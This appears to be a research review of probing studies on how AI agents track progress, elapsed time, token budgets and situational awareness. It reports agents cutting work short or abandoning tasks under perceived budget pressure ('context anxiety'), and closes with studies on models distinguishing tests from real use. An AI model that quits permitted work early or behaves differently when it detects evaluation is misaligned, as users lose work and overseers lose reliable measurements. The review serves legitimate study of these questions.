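The researchers put all attempts at a given task in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not score well by matching a problem statement to the results of other attempts at it. With shuffled labels, the scores fell to about 0.50. Probes that predicted whether an attempt passes all tests had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78 on the benchmark they were not trained on.

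The first row of the table is the least convincing. On SWE-Bench-Verified, over 92% of programs parse, which leaves few failures to learn from. On SWE-Bench-Pro, Laguna's probe already scored 0.76 after the first layer, compared with 0.78 at its best, while probes for the same label were close to chance on SWE-Bench-Verified. The probes for this label may mostly identify the programming language or the project. The probes for passing all tests improved much more with depth, from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen on SWE-Bench-Verified, so they probably detect something the model has computed.

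That could still be something simpler than correctness. Every task starts with failing tests, so the answer to the second question is always no until the first edit. The answers to the third and fourth questions are also no until then, by definition. A probe can therefore score well by detecting whether the agent has edited anything. If the first edit came 40% of the way through every run and half the programs after that point passed, a detector based only on whether an edit had happened would have an AUROC of 0.79.

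### What "ahead" means

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label k steps later, for k from 0 to 50. For Laguna and the label "passes all tests", the AUROC fell steeply over about 25 steps and then levelled off:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They call the distance over which prediction beats chance the agent's "latent programming horizon", and estimate it at roughly 25 steps. They conclude that agents have an idea of their future programs well before writing them.

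The same curve could arise without foresight. A program's status changes only when the agent edits the program, and edits are rare. If two edits fall at random in a run of 52 steps, a stretch of 5 steps has an 82% chance of containing no edit, and a stretch of 25 steps has a 26% chance. Some edits also leave the status unchanged. A probe that reads only the current status would therefore predict the near future well and do steadily worse further ahead, as more edits intervene.

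Task difficulty could account for the plateau. Suppose the program passes 60% of the time on half the tasks, the easy ones, and 40% of the time on the rest. A probe that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would score 0.60 at any distance, the same as the SWE-Bench-Pro score at 50 steps. Holding out whole tasks does not prevent this, because a probe can learn what easy tasks have in common.

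To use the same activations at every distance, the researchers left out the last 50 steps of each run, so a 60-step run contributes only its first ten. Many programs are still unedited that early in a run, which may be why Laguna's score for the present status on SWE-Bench-Pro rose from 0.73 in the full data to 0.82 here. When the researchers looked only 15 steps ahead, they could keep nearly all the runs, and the decline had the same shape.

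The controls in the study rule out some of these explanations but not others:

| What the probe might be using | Control | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in the training data | Shuffled labels | Yes |
| Memory of particular tasks | Whole tasks held out | Yes |
| Peculiarities of one benchmark | Test on the other benchmark | Yes, for the present status |
| How long the agent has worked, or whether it has edited anything | Predictor given the step number and the number of edits | No |
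| A status that will not change | Score only cases where the status changes within k steps | No |
| The difficulty of the task | Compare attempts at the same task, at the same step | No |
| Test results printed in the transcript | Classifier that reads the text | No |

One could partly check for difficulty by fitting a probe to activations from the end of the prompt, before the agent acts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits such probes to predict a model's success rate and how difficult people find a question. If a probe like this did as well as one fitted at step 20, the first 20 steps would have added nothing to the prediction.

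A stricter test would compare two attempts at the same task in which both programs are failing at step 20. At step 45, one agent makan edit that fixes its program, and the other makes an edit that does not. If a probe at step 20 could usually predict which edit would work, it would have to be using information specific to the run. That information might still be only that one agent had already found the right file, which makes success more likely whether or not the agent has a plan.

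A reanalysis of the same runs gives reason for caution. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, predicted whether a run would eventually succeed, which is a different target from the status of the program at a given step. They could identify the repository from the activations with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and read the length of the run with an R² of up to 0.98. (This must be mainly the length so far, since an activation from an early step could hardly predict the final length so closely.)

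They then fitted a predictor to only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns taken. After one, three, five and ten turns, this predictor beat the best activation probe for Laguna by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC, although neither distinguished much between attempts at the same task. The activations also contain position, so the probe probably scored lower because it is hard to fit 2,048 dimensions to limited data. But a researcher who had compared the probe only with chance would have credited the model with foresight, even though token position and turn count gave better predictions.

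### Success at each step

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, fitted a separate probe at every step. All the examples for a given probe have the same step number, so the probe cannot use it as a shortcut. Their agent was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school-science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores).

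The study measured how well a run was going at step t by letting the agent continue from that point several times and averaging the final rewards, which gives an estimate of the state's value. It labelled a step as successful only if the estimate was typical of successful steps and unusual for failing ones, and as failing only if the reverse was true. Steps in between got no label, so the probes did not have to classify the hardest cases.

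The probes' accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task and from 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 test cases per step. With 20 cases, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 51% to 91%.

The probes were most accurate near the start of a run. At step 2, the first step at which the agent does more than acknowledge its instructions, accuracy was 100% in ScienceWorld and 95% in ALFWorld. By step 10, it had fallen to 75% in ALFWorld. If the probes measured how the run was going, their accuracy should rise during the run. Their early accuracy suggests that they detect which tasks the agent can do, but the paper doesn't compare runs of the same task, which would be needed to confirm this.

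Kaur and colleagues also pushed the activations along the "success" direction at step 3, which raised the agent's accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%, or about one task in 90. They report no comparison with a random direction, and a gain this small is poor evidence that the agent uses the "success" direction.

### What the step number leaves unexplained

A few studies have measured how much information an agent's activations contain beyond the step number. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measures how much an earlier plan still affects the model. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan before its second action in ALFWorld, then replayed the same actions and observations without the request or the reply. Before each action, they compared the activations in the two versions using one minus their cosine similarity, so 0 means no difference in direction.

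Averaged over 15 layers, this contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The plan's effect on the activations faded quickly, perhaps partly because the model's later remarks, which appear in both versions, repeat parts of the plan.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations from the version with the plan, to predict the contrast at later actions on unseen tasks. The probe explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.847). A predictor given only the number of actions since the plan, and its square, explained 58% (R² = 0.575). Counting actions was therefore enough to reach about two thirds of the probe's score, but the activations added some predictive information. The comparison slightly favours the probe because the researchers chose its layer using all the tasks, including those in the test sets.

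The extra information may be about token position rather than the plan. The contrast may shrink as more text accumulates after the plan, and the amount of text per action varies, so a representation of token position would predict the contrast better than the number of actions does. Adding the token count to the baseline would test this. The step number was almost perfectly readable, with an R² of 0.978 at the same layer and 0.998 at an earlier one.

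A model can also track which step it is on without numbered steps in its text. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes to recognise particular steps in reasoning with the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. On reasoning without such headings, the probes still reached accuracies above 0.82 at their best layers. Any probe for an agent's progress could therefore rely on accurate information in the activations about how many steps have passed, so it needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps.

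Mehta and Datta found no reliable effect when they steered the model along a direction derived from the contrast. With the weakest steering, the success rate rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, a difference well within chance, and stronger steering lowered it by 3.3 points.

### What the transcript already contains

The other necessary baseline is the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a small file system in which an agent must move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agent sees the state of every lock at the start. It sometimes receives a message that a background job has toggled a file's lock, but the message doesn't include the new state. The agent has to work out the new state from the history, much as a coding agent has to work out whether its latest edit has undone an earlier repair.

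The study compared linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations with several ways of reading the transcript. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on locked files and accuracy on unlocked files, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.79 |
| Text classifier based on word frequencies | 0.77 |
| Last state written in the text | 0.76 |
| Replaying all events in order | 1.00 |

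The probe's lead over the text classifier could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 3.7 points). The classifier is a very crude baseline because it ignores word order. Replay gets every lock right, so the transcript contained the full answer, but that answer was not linearly readable from the activations.

The probes did worst when tracking was most needed. In a second set of probes, the AUROC was about 0.9 while the last written state was still correct, but only 0.54 to 0.61 after an odd number of toggles had reversed it. A probe for whether a program passes its tests could have the same weakness. It might do well overall by repeating the last test result in the transcript, but fail after an edit that the agent has not yet tested. Silva and colleagues could check this in their data by scoring the steps after untested edits separately.

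Another control is to have a different model read the transcript. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B's activations to look for failures in its runs, and found that activations from other models reading the same runs worked almost as well. Much of the signal must therefore be available from the transcript itself. The agent could still use that signal, but the signal isn't evidence that the agent represents anything about the run's future beyond what the transcript reveals.

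### Recomputed or maintained progress

At step 40, an agent can compute its progress by attending to the words "all tests passed" at step 38. Or it may have already formed an estimate of its progress at step 38, which it now retrieves and updates. A probe at step 40 would decode progress in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether the model maintains a running estimate or recomputes its progress from the record whenever it needs it.

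*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the past can affect a prediction through the text in the context or through a separate, persistent state of fixed size. An observation that has dropped out of the context can still affect predictions through that state. An ordinary transformer lacks such a state and can maintain a variable only in the activations at earlier tokens, which later tokens can attend to.

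Updating a variable this way is difficult, for a reason that Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. Suppose each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Information in a transformer flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so when a model updates a state step by step, it must compute each new state at least one layer above the previous one. A 40-layer model can therefore make only about 40 updates in a row, unless it has a shortcut that computes the current state without working through every earlier one. The number of steps taken has an easy shortcut, because attention can add up all the steps at once. The latest test result also has one, because earlier results no longer matter. There may be no shortcut for a sequence of edits that undo and depend on one another. In that case, the model can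 write the state down as text, which it then processes again from the bottom layer.

Experiments on simpler tasks mostly support recomputation. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions that added, removed or moved objects, and then asked about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe at the last token before the answer was almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in that box (chance is 50%). A probe for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). At that token, the model represented the contents of the box in question but apparently kept no record of the others. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in the text makes such a record unnecessary.

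In the file system, the agent did most of the recomputing in its written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, it broke the locking rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%, even if the researchers deleted all its earlier reasoning from the context. Keeping the earlier reasoning made little further difference in eight-turn episodes, but it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7% in sixteen-turn episodes, so stored reasoning can matter more as a task gets longer.

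The reasoning text also affected the agent's actions. Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 cases when they inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version. A monitor that reads progress from activations before the reasoning starts may therefore miss the computation that determines the next action.

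To find out which account holds for progress, researchers would need to intervene. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) lists several algorithms a transformer might use to track a changing state, and works out what probes and transplanted activations should show for each. The same approach gives different predictions here:

| Experiment | If the model maintains progress | If it recomputes progress |
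|---|---|---|
| Alter the progress reading at step 20, leave the text alone, and read it again at step 30 | The later reading shifts too | The later reading matches the text |
| After step 20, block attention to the earlier commands and results, but not to the tokens that carry the reading | The reading survives | The reading is lost |
| Undo an edit without any mention of it in the text | The reading stays the same until new evidence arrives | The same |

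The last experiment cannot separate the two accounts because neither a stored estimate nor the transcript contains the change. The first experiment needs an edit that has been shown to reach later layers, which the attempt to steer π0.5 lacked. None of the agent studies ran either of the first two experiments on progress. Both accounts could also be partly right. For example, a model could store the result of each test and recount the results at every step.

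The answer affects what happens when an agent's context fills up and software deletes or summarises the older messages. In a separate trial by Mehta and Datta, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of ALFWorld runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%). The deleted messages also contained facts about the rooms and objects, so the drop can't be attributed to the lost record of progress alone. But an agent that recomputes its progress from the transcript can recover only what the remaining text records.

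## How models behave when time or budget runs out

An agent that is running out of time or budget can change how it works, for instance by skipping tests or finishing early. Whether such changes show that the model has an internal estimate of the time or budget left depends on the kind of limit and on the information the model has about it.

| Limit | Can the model keep count from its context? | What the tests below tell it |
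|---|---|---|
| Steps or rounds | Yes, from its earlier turns | The limit, or only the current round |
| Tokens or context window | Roughly, from the length of the text | Both limit and running count, the limit alone, or neither |
| Spending on tools | The calls, but not their prices | Nothing, or the calls used and left |
| Wall-clock time | Only indirectly | The deadline once, or the time left at every turn |

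If a model is given a running count along with its time or budget limit, it doesn't have to track its own usage and only has to choose how to respond.

### Estimating time from text

Language models process tokens, not seconds. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that a model could still infer elapsed time from the amount of text:

seconds = tokens × seconds per token

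At a constant speed, a reply with more tokens takes longer to generate. At 0.02 seconds per token, for example, 3,000 tokens take a minute. To test whether models could judge generation time, the researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The prompt said that one model had written everything at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt included token counts.

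In the hardest version, timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, while the prompt also gave the token counts. Two reasoning models followed the timestamps and were right in 94% and 99% of cases. Two other large models were right in 40% and 49%, and two small ones in 13% and 16%. The replies were finished text written by someone else, so these results show that models associate length with duration, but not that a model keeps track of time during its own work.

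Text length is also a poor measure of elapsed time for an agent that uses tools. In the runs that *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) timed, tools took 54% to 73% of the wall-clock time, so an agent with a perfect token count would have no direct record of more than half the elapsed time.

Models are also poor at forecasting how long a task will take them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that their estimates were four to seven times too long. A wrong conversion from tokens to seconds could produce that error even if the models had forecast the number of tokens perfectly. But it would not explain why they did no better than chance at picking the longer of two tasks when the harder-looking one was not necessarily slower. They seem to rely on how complicated a task looks.

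The text of a conversation doesn't show how much time passed between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up, after a short, medium or long gap. Human annotators judged whether the agent should check again. Stock prices, for example, are out of date within minutes, while archival records hardly change. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which annotators clearly agreed and scored 18 models on how well their choices matched the annotators', with guessing scoring 50%.

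The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. The models called tools more often in longer conversations whether or not they had timestamps, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information is. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Training on the annotators' preferences greatly improved the scores, which suggests that models can learn to use timestamps but mostly have not.

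### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time the model took to generate it plus the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. Both copies knew this rule and the deadline. In one condition, they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

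The agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the display and 97 of 300 with it. Their offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the odds of an offer being accepted were more than six times as high with the display. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time.

The missing information was not entirely out of reach. Negotiations without the display averaged 627 words, which at the stated rate use up 251 seconds, out of an average limit of 300. An agent that kept a good count of the words could have worked out most of the elapsed time. To see whether agents would do so on request, Sehgal and colleagues told them to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before every move. The percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal was:

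| Model | Deadline stated once | Remaining time shown | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

The instruction helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the clock did, so the model's earlier failures did not come from an inability to make a useful estimate. Neither the instruction nor repeating the original deadline at every turn helped GPT-5-mini, though the repeated deadline helped the other two models a little.

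GPT-5.1-chat-latest also reached more deals when it was told at every turn that the deadline was approaching, but not how much time was left, than when it was shown the countdown. Some of the benefit of a displayed clock may therefore come from prompting the agent to settle, rather than from correcting its estimate of the time.

The effect also varied between models. Five of ten model configurations improved by a statistically significant amount when they saw the remaining time. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations whether or not it saw the remaining time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal, so its results are weak evidence about its sense of time.

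Training can help a model make better use of a clock. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check its remaining time with a tool. When its time budget was cut by a quarter, the trained model adjusted its reasoning and finished more tasks on time, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B could not adapt.

### Overrunning a token limit, or stopping short of it

Models can exceed a token budget even though it needs no conversion to seconds. In *Engagement Process* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer solved 78.6% of mathematics problems when the instructions called for a 1,000-token budget, but only 28.4% of its answers were both correct and within the budget. A version trained with a 16,000-token limit solved 78.2%, with only 3.7% both correct and within the budget. The training limit probably changed the usual length of the models' answers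 without teaching either model to follow a stated budget.

Models can also make the opposite error and stop too soon. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) describes this behaviour in Devin, the company's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that it was near the end of its context window (the most text it can process at once), even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. A reminder at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition added another at the end.

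Cognition also tried switching on a version of the model with a million-token window while capping its use at 200,000 tokens, and this worked well. After 150,000 tokens, a model that assumes a limit of 200,000 would expect to have 50,000 left, while one that assumes a limit of a million would expect 850,000. The number of tokens used is the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was responding to the limit it assumed. Cognition published no figures for this comparison.

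According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software gives Sonnet 4.5 the size of its context window at the start and, after each tool call, adds a message with the number of tokens used and remaining. Cognition's account does not mention these messages, and it is unclear why a model that received them would underestimate how many tokens it had left. The software labels each update a system warning, which might encourage an agent to hurry however many tokens remain.

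The behaviour faded in later models, but the cause is hard to isolate. In a post on building long-running applications, Anthropic reports that summarising the earlier conversation was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers had to restart the agent with an empty context and a written handover. They could drop the restarts with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problem as gone. However, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic token messages. Opus 4.5 may have improved because it judges its limits better, or because it does not receive these messages.

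Experience with a newer model makes the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its own work or suggests starting a new session, most often when the software around it shows how many tokens remain. The guide advises developers to hide the number or tell the model that it has ample room. Yet Anthropic also offers a countdown as a feature. *Task budgets* explains how developers can set a token budget for a whole task so that the model paces itself and finishes in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it.

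### Giving up before the limit is near

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) examined a related behaviour, giving up on a long answer in advance. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. All 270 problems fitted within the models' output limits. A panel of language models searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. Such statements accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66% of DeepSeek R1's and 42% of Kimi K2 Thinking's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. These results do not contradict Cognition's observations, which concern work near the end of a full window.

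After each answer, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. The estimates were about 24% too high where the reasoning contained such statements and 19% too low where it did not. They conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But stopping early could itself make the estimates look too high, because they are compared with the tokens used. If a full solution takes 10,000 tokens and a model stops after 5,000, an accurate estimate of the full solution is twice the number of tokens used. Asking for the estimate before the answer and checking it against a completed solution would avoid this problem.

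Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the output included complaints about length, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Among correct answers, those with such complaints were 54% longer. These are correlations, and a bad start may lead to both the complaints and a wrong answer.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements. On five-disk puzzles, which were not in the training set, the rate of these statements fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, or two more of the 30 puzzles solved. Training on all correct solutions, including those with the statements, reduced accuracy to 46.7%, so the filtering clearly mattered in this comparison. It is less clear whether the training improved the model's estimates, since the model may have only learned not to write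 these statements.

### Budgets for searching

Agents can also leave a budget unused because they stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents separate limits on searches and page visits. A module called Budget Tracker told the agent after every call how many of each it had used and had left. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, Gemini 2.5 Pro had these results:

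| Limit per tool | Budget shown | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool added less than half a search per question, so the agent usually stopped before reaching the limit. When a tracker showed the agent its budget, a limit of ten calls per tool matched the accuracy it reached with a hidden limit of 100. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp by one to two percentage points for each of three models.

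An agent can count its own searches from the transcript, so the display mainly adds the limit. But the tracker also begins with advice on how to search with a large or small budget, and this comparison does not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the numbers. An agent given the same advice and a count that never changed would be a useful control.

### The last round of a repeated game

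Repeated games offer a cleaner test because game theory predicts how knowing which round is last should affect behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

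If both players know that round 10 is the last, their choices in it can't affect later rounds, so both should defect. Cooperation in round 9 then can't earn goodwill in round 10, so both should defect there too. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) explains that repeating this argument, called backward induction, leads to defection in every round. If the end is random, the argument can't start because no round is known to be the last. With these payoffs, two players who each respond to any defection by defecting in every later round can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.5.

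*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games of cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% until round 9 and fell to 0.0% in round 10. It therefore applied backward induction to the final round but did not extend it to earlier rounds. Another group of models still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. In earlier experiments with people, final-round cooperation typically settled at 10% to 20%.

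Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation suggests that it combined the round number with the known end. The other models' steady cooperation doesn't show that they stopped tracking the round number, since a model may represent that the game is ending and cooperate anyway. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model noted that the game had a 75% chance of ending after any round and then cooperated to build trust. With the payoffs above, a 25% chance of another round is too low to sustain cooperation.

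Backward induction applies only when players know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) showed players the current round number but did not tell them that the game would stop after round 15. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly treated this as a departure from backward induction, which the current version corrects.

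Testing the same model in fixed-length games and in games with a stated chance of continuing helps show whether it responds to a known end in general or to the current round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated less in fixed-length games, but its cooperation did not drop in the last round. Smaller models behaved similarly in both types of game. The larger model apparently associated fixed-length games with less cooperation, without adjusting its choices as the end approached.

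### Linking behaviour to an internal estimate

How a model behaves near a limit depends on its count of what it has used, the limit itself, any conversion between units and the rule for acting on the result. An error in one can look like an error in another. A model might count its tokens perfectly and still miss a wall-clock deadline because it doesn't know its own speed or because its tools are slow. It might also know the time but fail to make concessions. An agent can therefore perform poorly against a clock even if it has the accurate step and position signals that probes detect in agents.

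Hurrying also doesn't show that a model's count is accurate. Sonnet 4.5 stopped early with plenty of room left, which is evidence that it had estimated the limit incorrectly. If a displayed countdown triggers the hurrying, the behaviour may not be evidence of an estimate at all, because the model could be reacting to the wording, as GPT-5.1-chat-latest did to the message about urgency.

Researchers could test the link directly by changing the internal estimate while keeping the displayed budget the same. They would need an open model that demonstrably hurries when its budget is low. They would take transcripts of unfinished coding tasks and make two copies of each, identical except that one displays 100,000 remaining tokens and the other 10,000. Both copies are at the same point in the same task, so the difference in the model's activations would reflect the budget rather than the amount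 of work done or the length of the text.

Averaging this difference over many tasks, at tokens well after the display, gives a vector d from "100,000 left" to "10,000 left". Some of the displays should use words or percentages, so that d does not merely encode particular digits. On new tasks that display 100,000, the researchers would then add d to the activations z in several layers:

z′ = z + d

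The text would still show 100,000 tokens. Before measuring the agent's behaviour, the researchers would have to check that probes in later layers and at later tokens also read a lower budget. The attempt to steer progress in π0.5 failed at this step. They would then measure how often the agent ends the task, how many more tool calls it makes and whether it still runs the tests.

The edit's effect can be expressed as a share of the effect of actually changing the displayed token count. Suppose agents finish early in 5% of runs that display 100,000 tokens, 45% of runs that display 10,000 and 35% of edited runs. The edit then reproduces (35 − 5)/(45 − 5), or 75%, of the real effect. Random vectors of the same length should have a much smaller effect. Subtracting d in runs that display 10,000 should make the agent keep working.

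| After the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Later readings fall and the agent hurries | The agent acts on the internal estimate |
| Later readings fall but behaviour stays the same | The estimate is readable, but this behaviour doesn't depend on it |
| Later readings return to the displayed value | The model rereads the budget from the text |

A vector for general urgency could also make the agent hurry. To rule this out, the researchers would repeat the experiment with intermediate budgets and check that the agent's pace follows the size of the shift. They would also apply d in runs where the agent is told the limit once and never sees a count. If d shifts behaviour there by a similar amount, it probably acts on the model's internal estimate, not only on its reading of a displayed number.

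## What an internal clock adds to situational awareness

An agent that hurries because its budget is nearly used up is responding to its own circumstances. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with its use of that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and apply this knowledge to itself, which the paper calls self-locating knowledge. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

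Researchers mostly study the observable results of this knowledge. According to the review *AI Awareness* (2025), they test whether a model can tell training, evaluation and deployment apart, whether it notices important features of its environment, and whether it adapts its decisions. Four parts of situational awareness concern time:

| Part | Question | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
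| Position in the episode | How long has this task run, and how much is done? | Elapsed time, remaining time or progress |
| Position in the context window | How much text is there, and how much more will fit? | Token position and the size of the window |
| Calendar date | What is today's date? | A date in the prompt, or the starting date plus elapsed time |
| Stage of development | Is this training, testing or real use? | Knowledge of how these situations differ |

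Clock and progress variables are directly relevant only to the first two rows. They give only part of the answer for the context window, because the model has to get the window's size from the prompt or from training. They help even less with the date. If a model is wrong by a year about when an hour-long coding task started, a perfect clock corrects only one hour of the error.

### Historical dates and today's date

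Language models represent dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes for dates to the activations of Llama-2 models at the last token of names, such as those of historical figures. *The Other Mind* (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of years, and probed about 500,000 pairs for several measures of distance, including a logarithmic one. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the years from 1990 to 2024 lie along a line in five languages and three date formats. All these probes concern dates mentioned in a text, and a model could place those dates correctly without representing which one is today's.

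van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for the present year in two ways. They asked models for it directly, and they also inferred it from grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and after a year far enough in the future it predicts "is" or "will". The first year at which present and future forms become more likely than past ones is the model's implied current year. In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, this year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also gave a year close to the end of their training data when asked directly.

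The two answers agree, but they do not come from a common variable. This is what happened when the researchers tried to move versions of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, to 1988:

| Change | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt gives the year as 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 | 1988 |

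Across 351 target years, a version trained to use such system prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses fit the target year only 1.7% of the time. The prompt worked better on the tenses of some larger models, but the tenses of the best one, Qwen3.5-27B, fit only 53.3% of the target years.

In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that controls tense. When they replaced the activation along it with one from a sentence with a different year, the predicted verb's tense changed to match. The direction encodes which tense goes with the year in the sentence, not today's date. They found no consistent pathway behind the model's answers to direct questions.

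A model that takes the end of its training data as the current date will be behind, even if it dates that data correctly. Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, and Anthropic released the model on September 1, so it would be about two months behind at release and further behind every month after that. Some models also misjudge when their data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gives. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, but its developer gives August 2023. Developers can avoid the problem by putting the current date in the prompt, as Llama 3's system prompt does.

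### Telling a test from real use

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Fine-tuning on instructions helped much more than increasing model size did.

Much of this ability comes from recognising the format of a test. A multiple-choice question looks like an exam even when a real user pastes it into a chat. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, about chance. Probes have the same weakness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), ordinary probes labelled over 94% of real requests in a benchmark format as tests. Probes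 trained on data that separated format from purpose did learn the purpose, but both kinds of probe classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as real use, so neither is a good general detector of tests.

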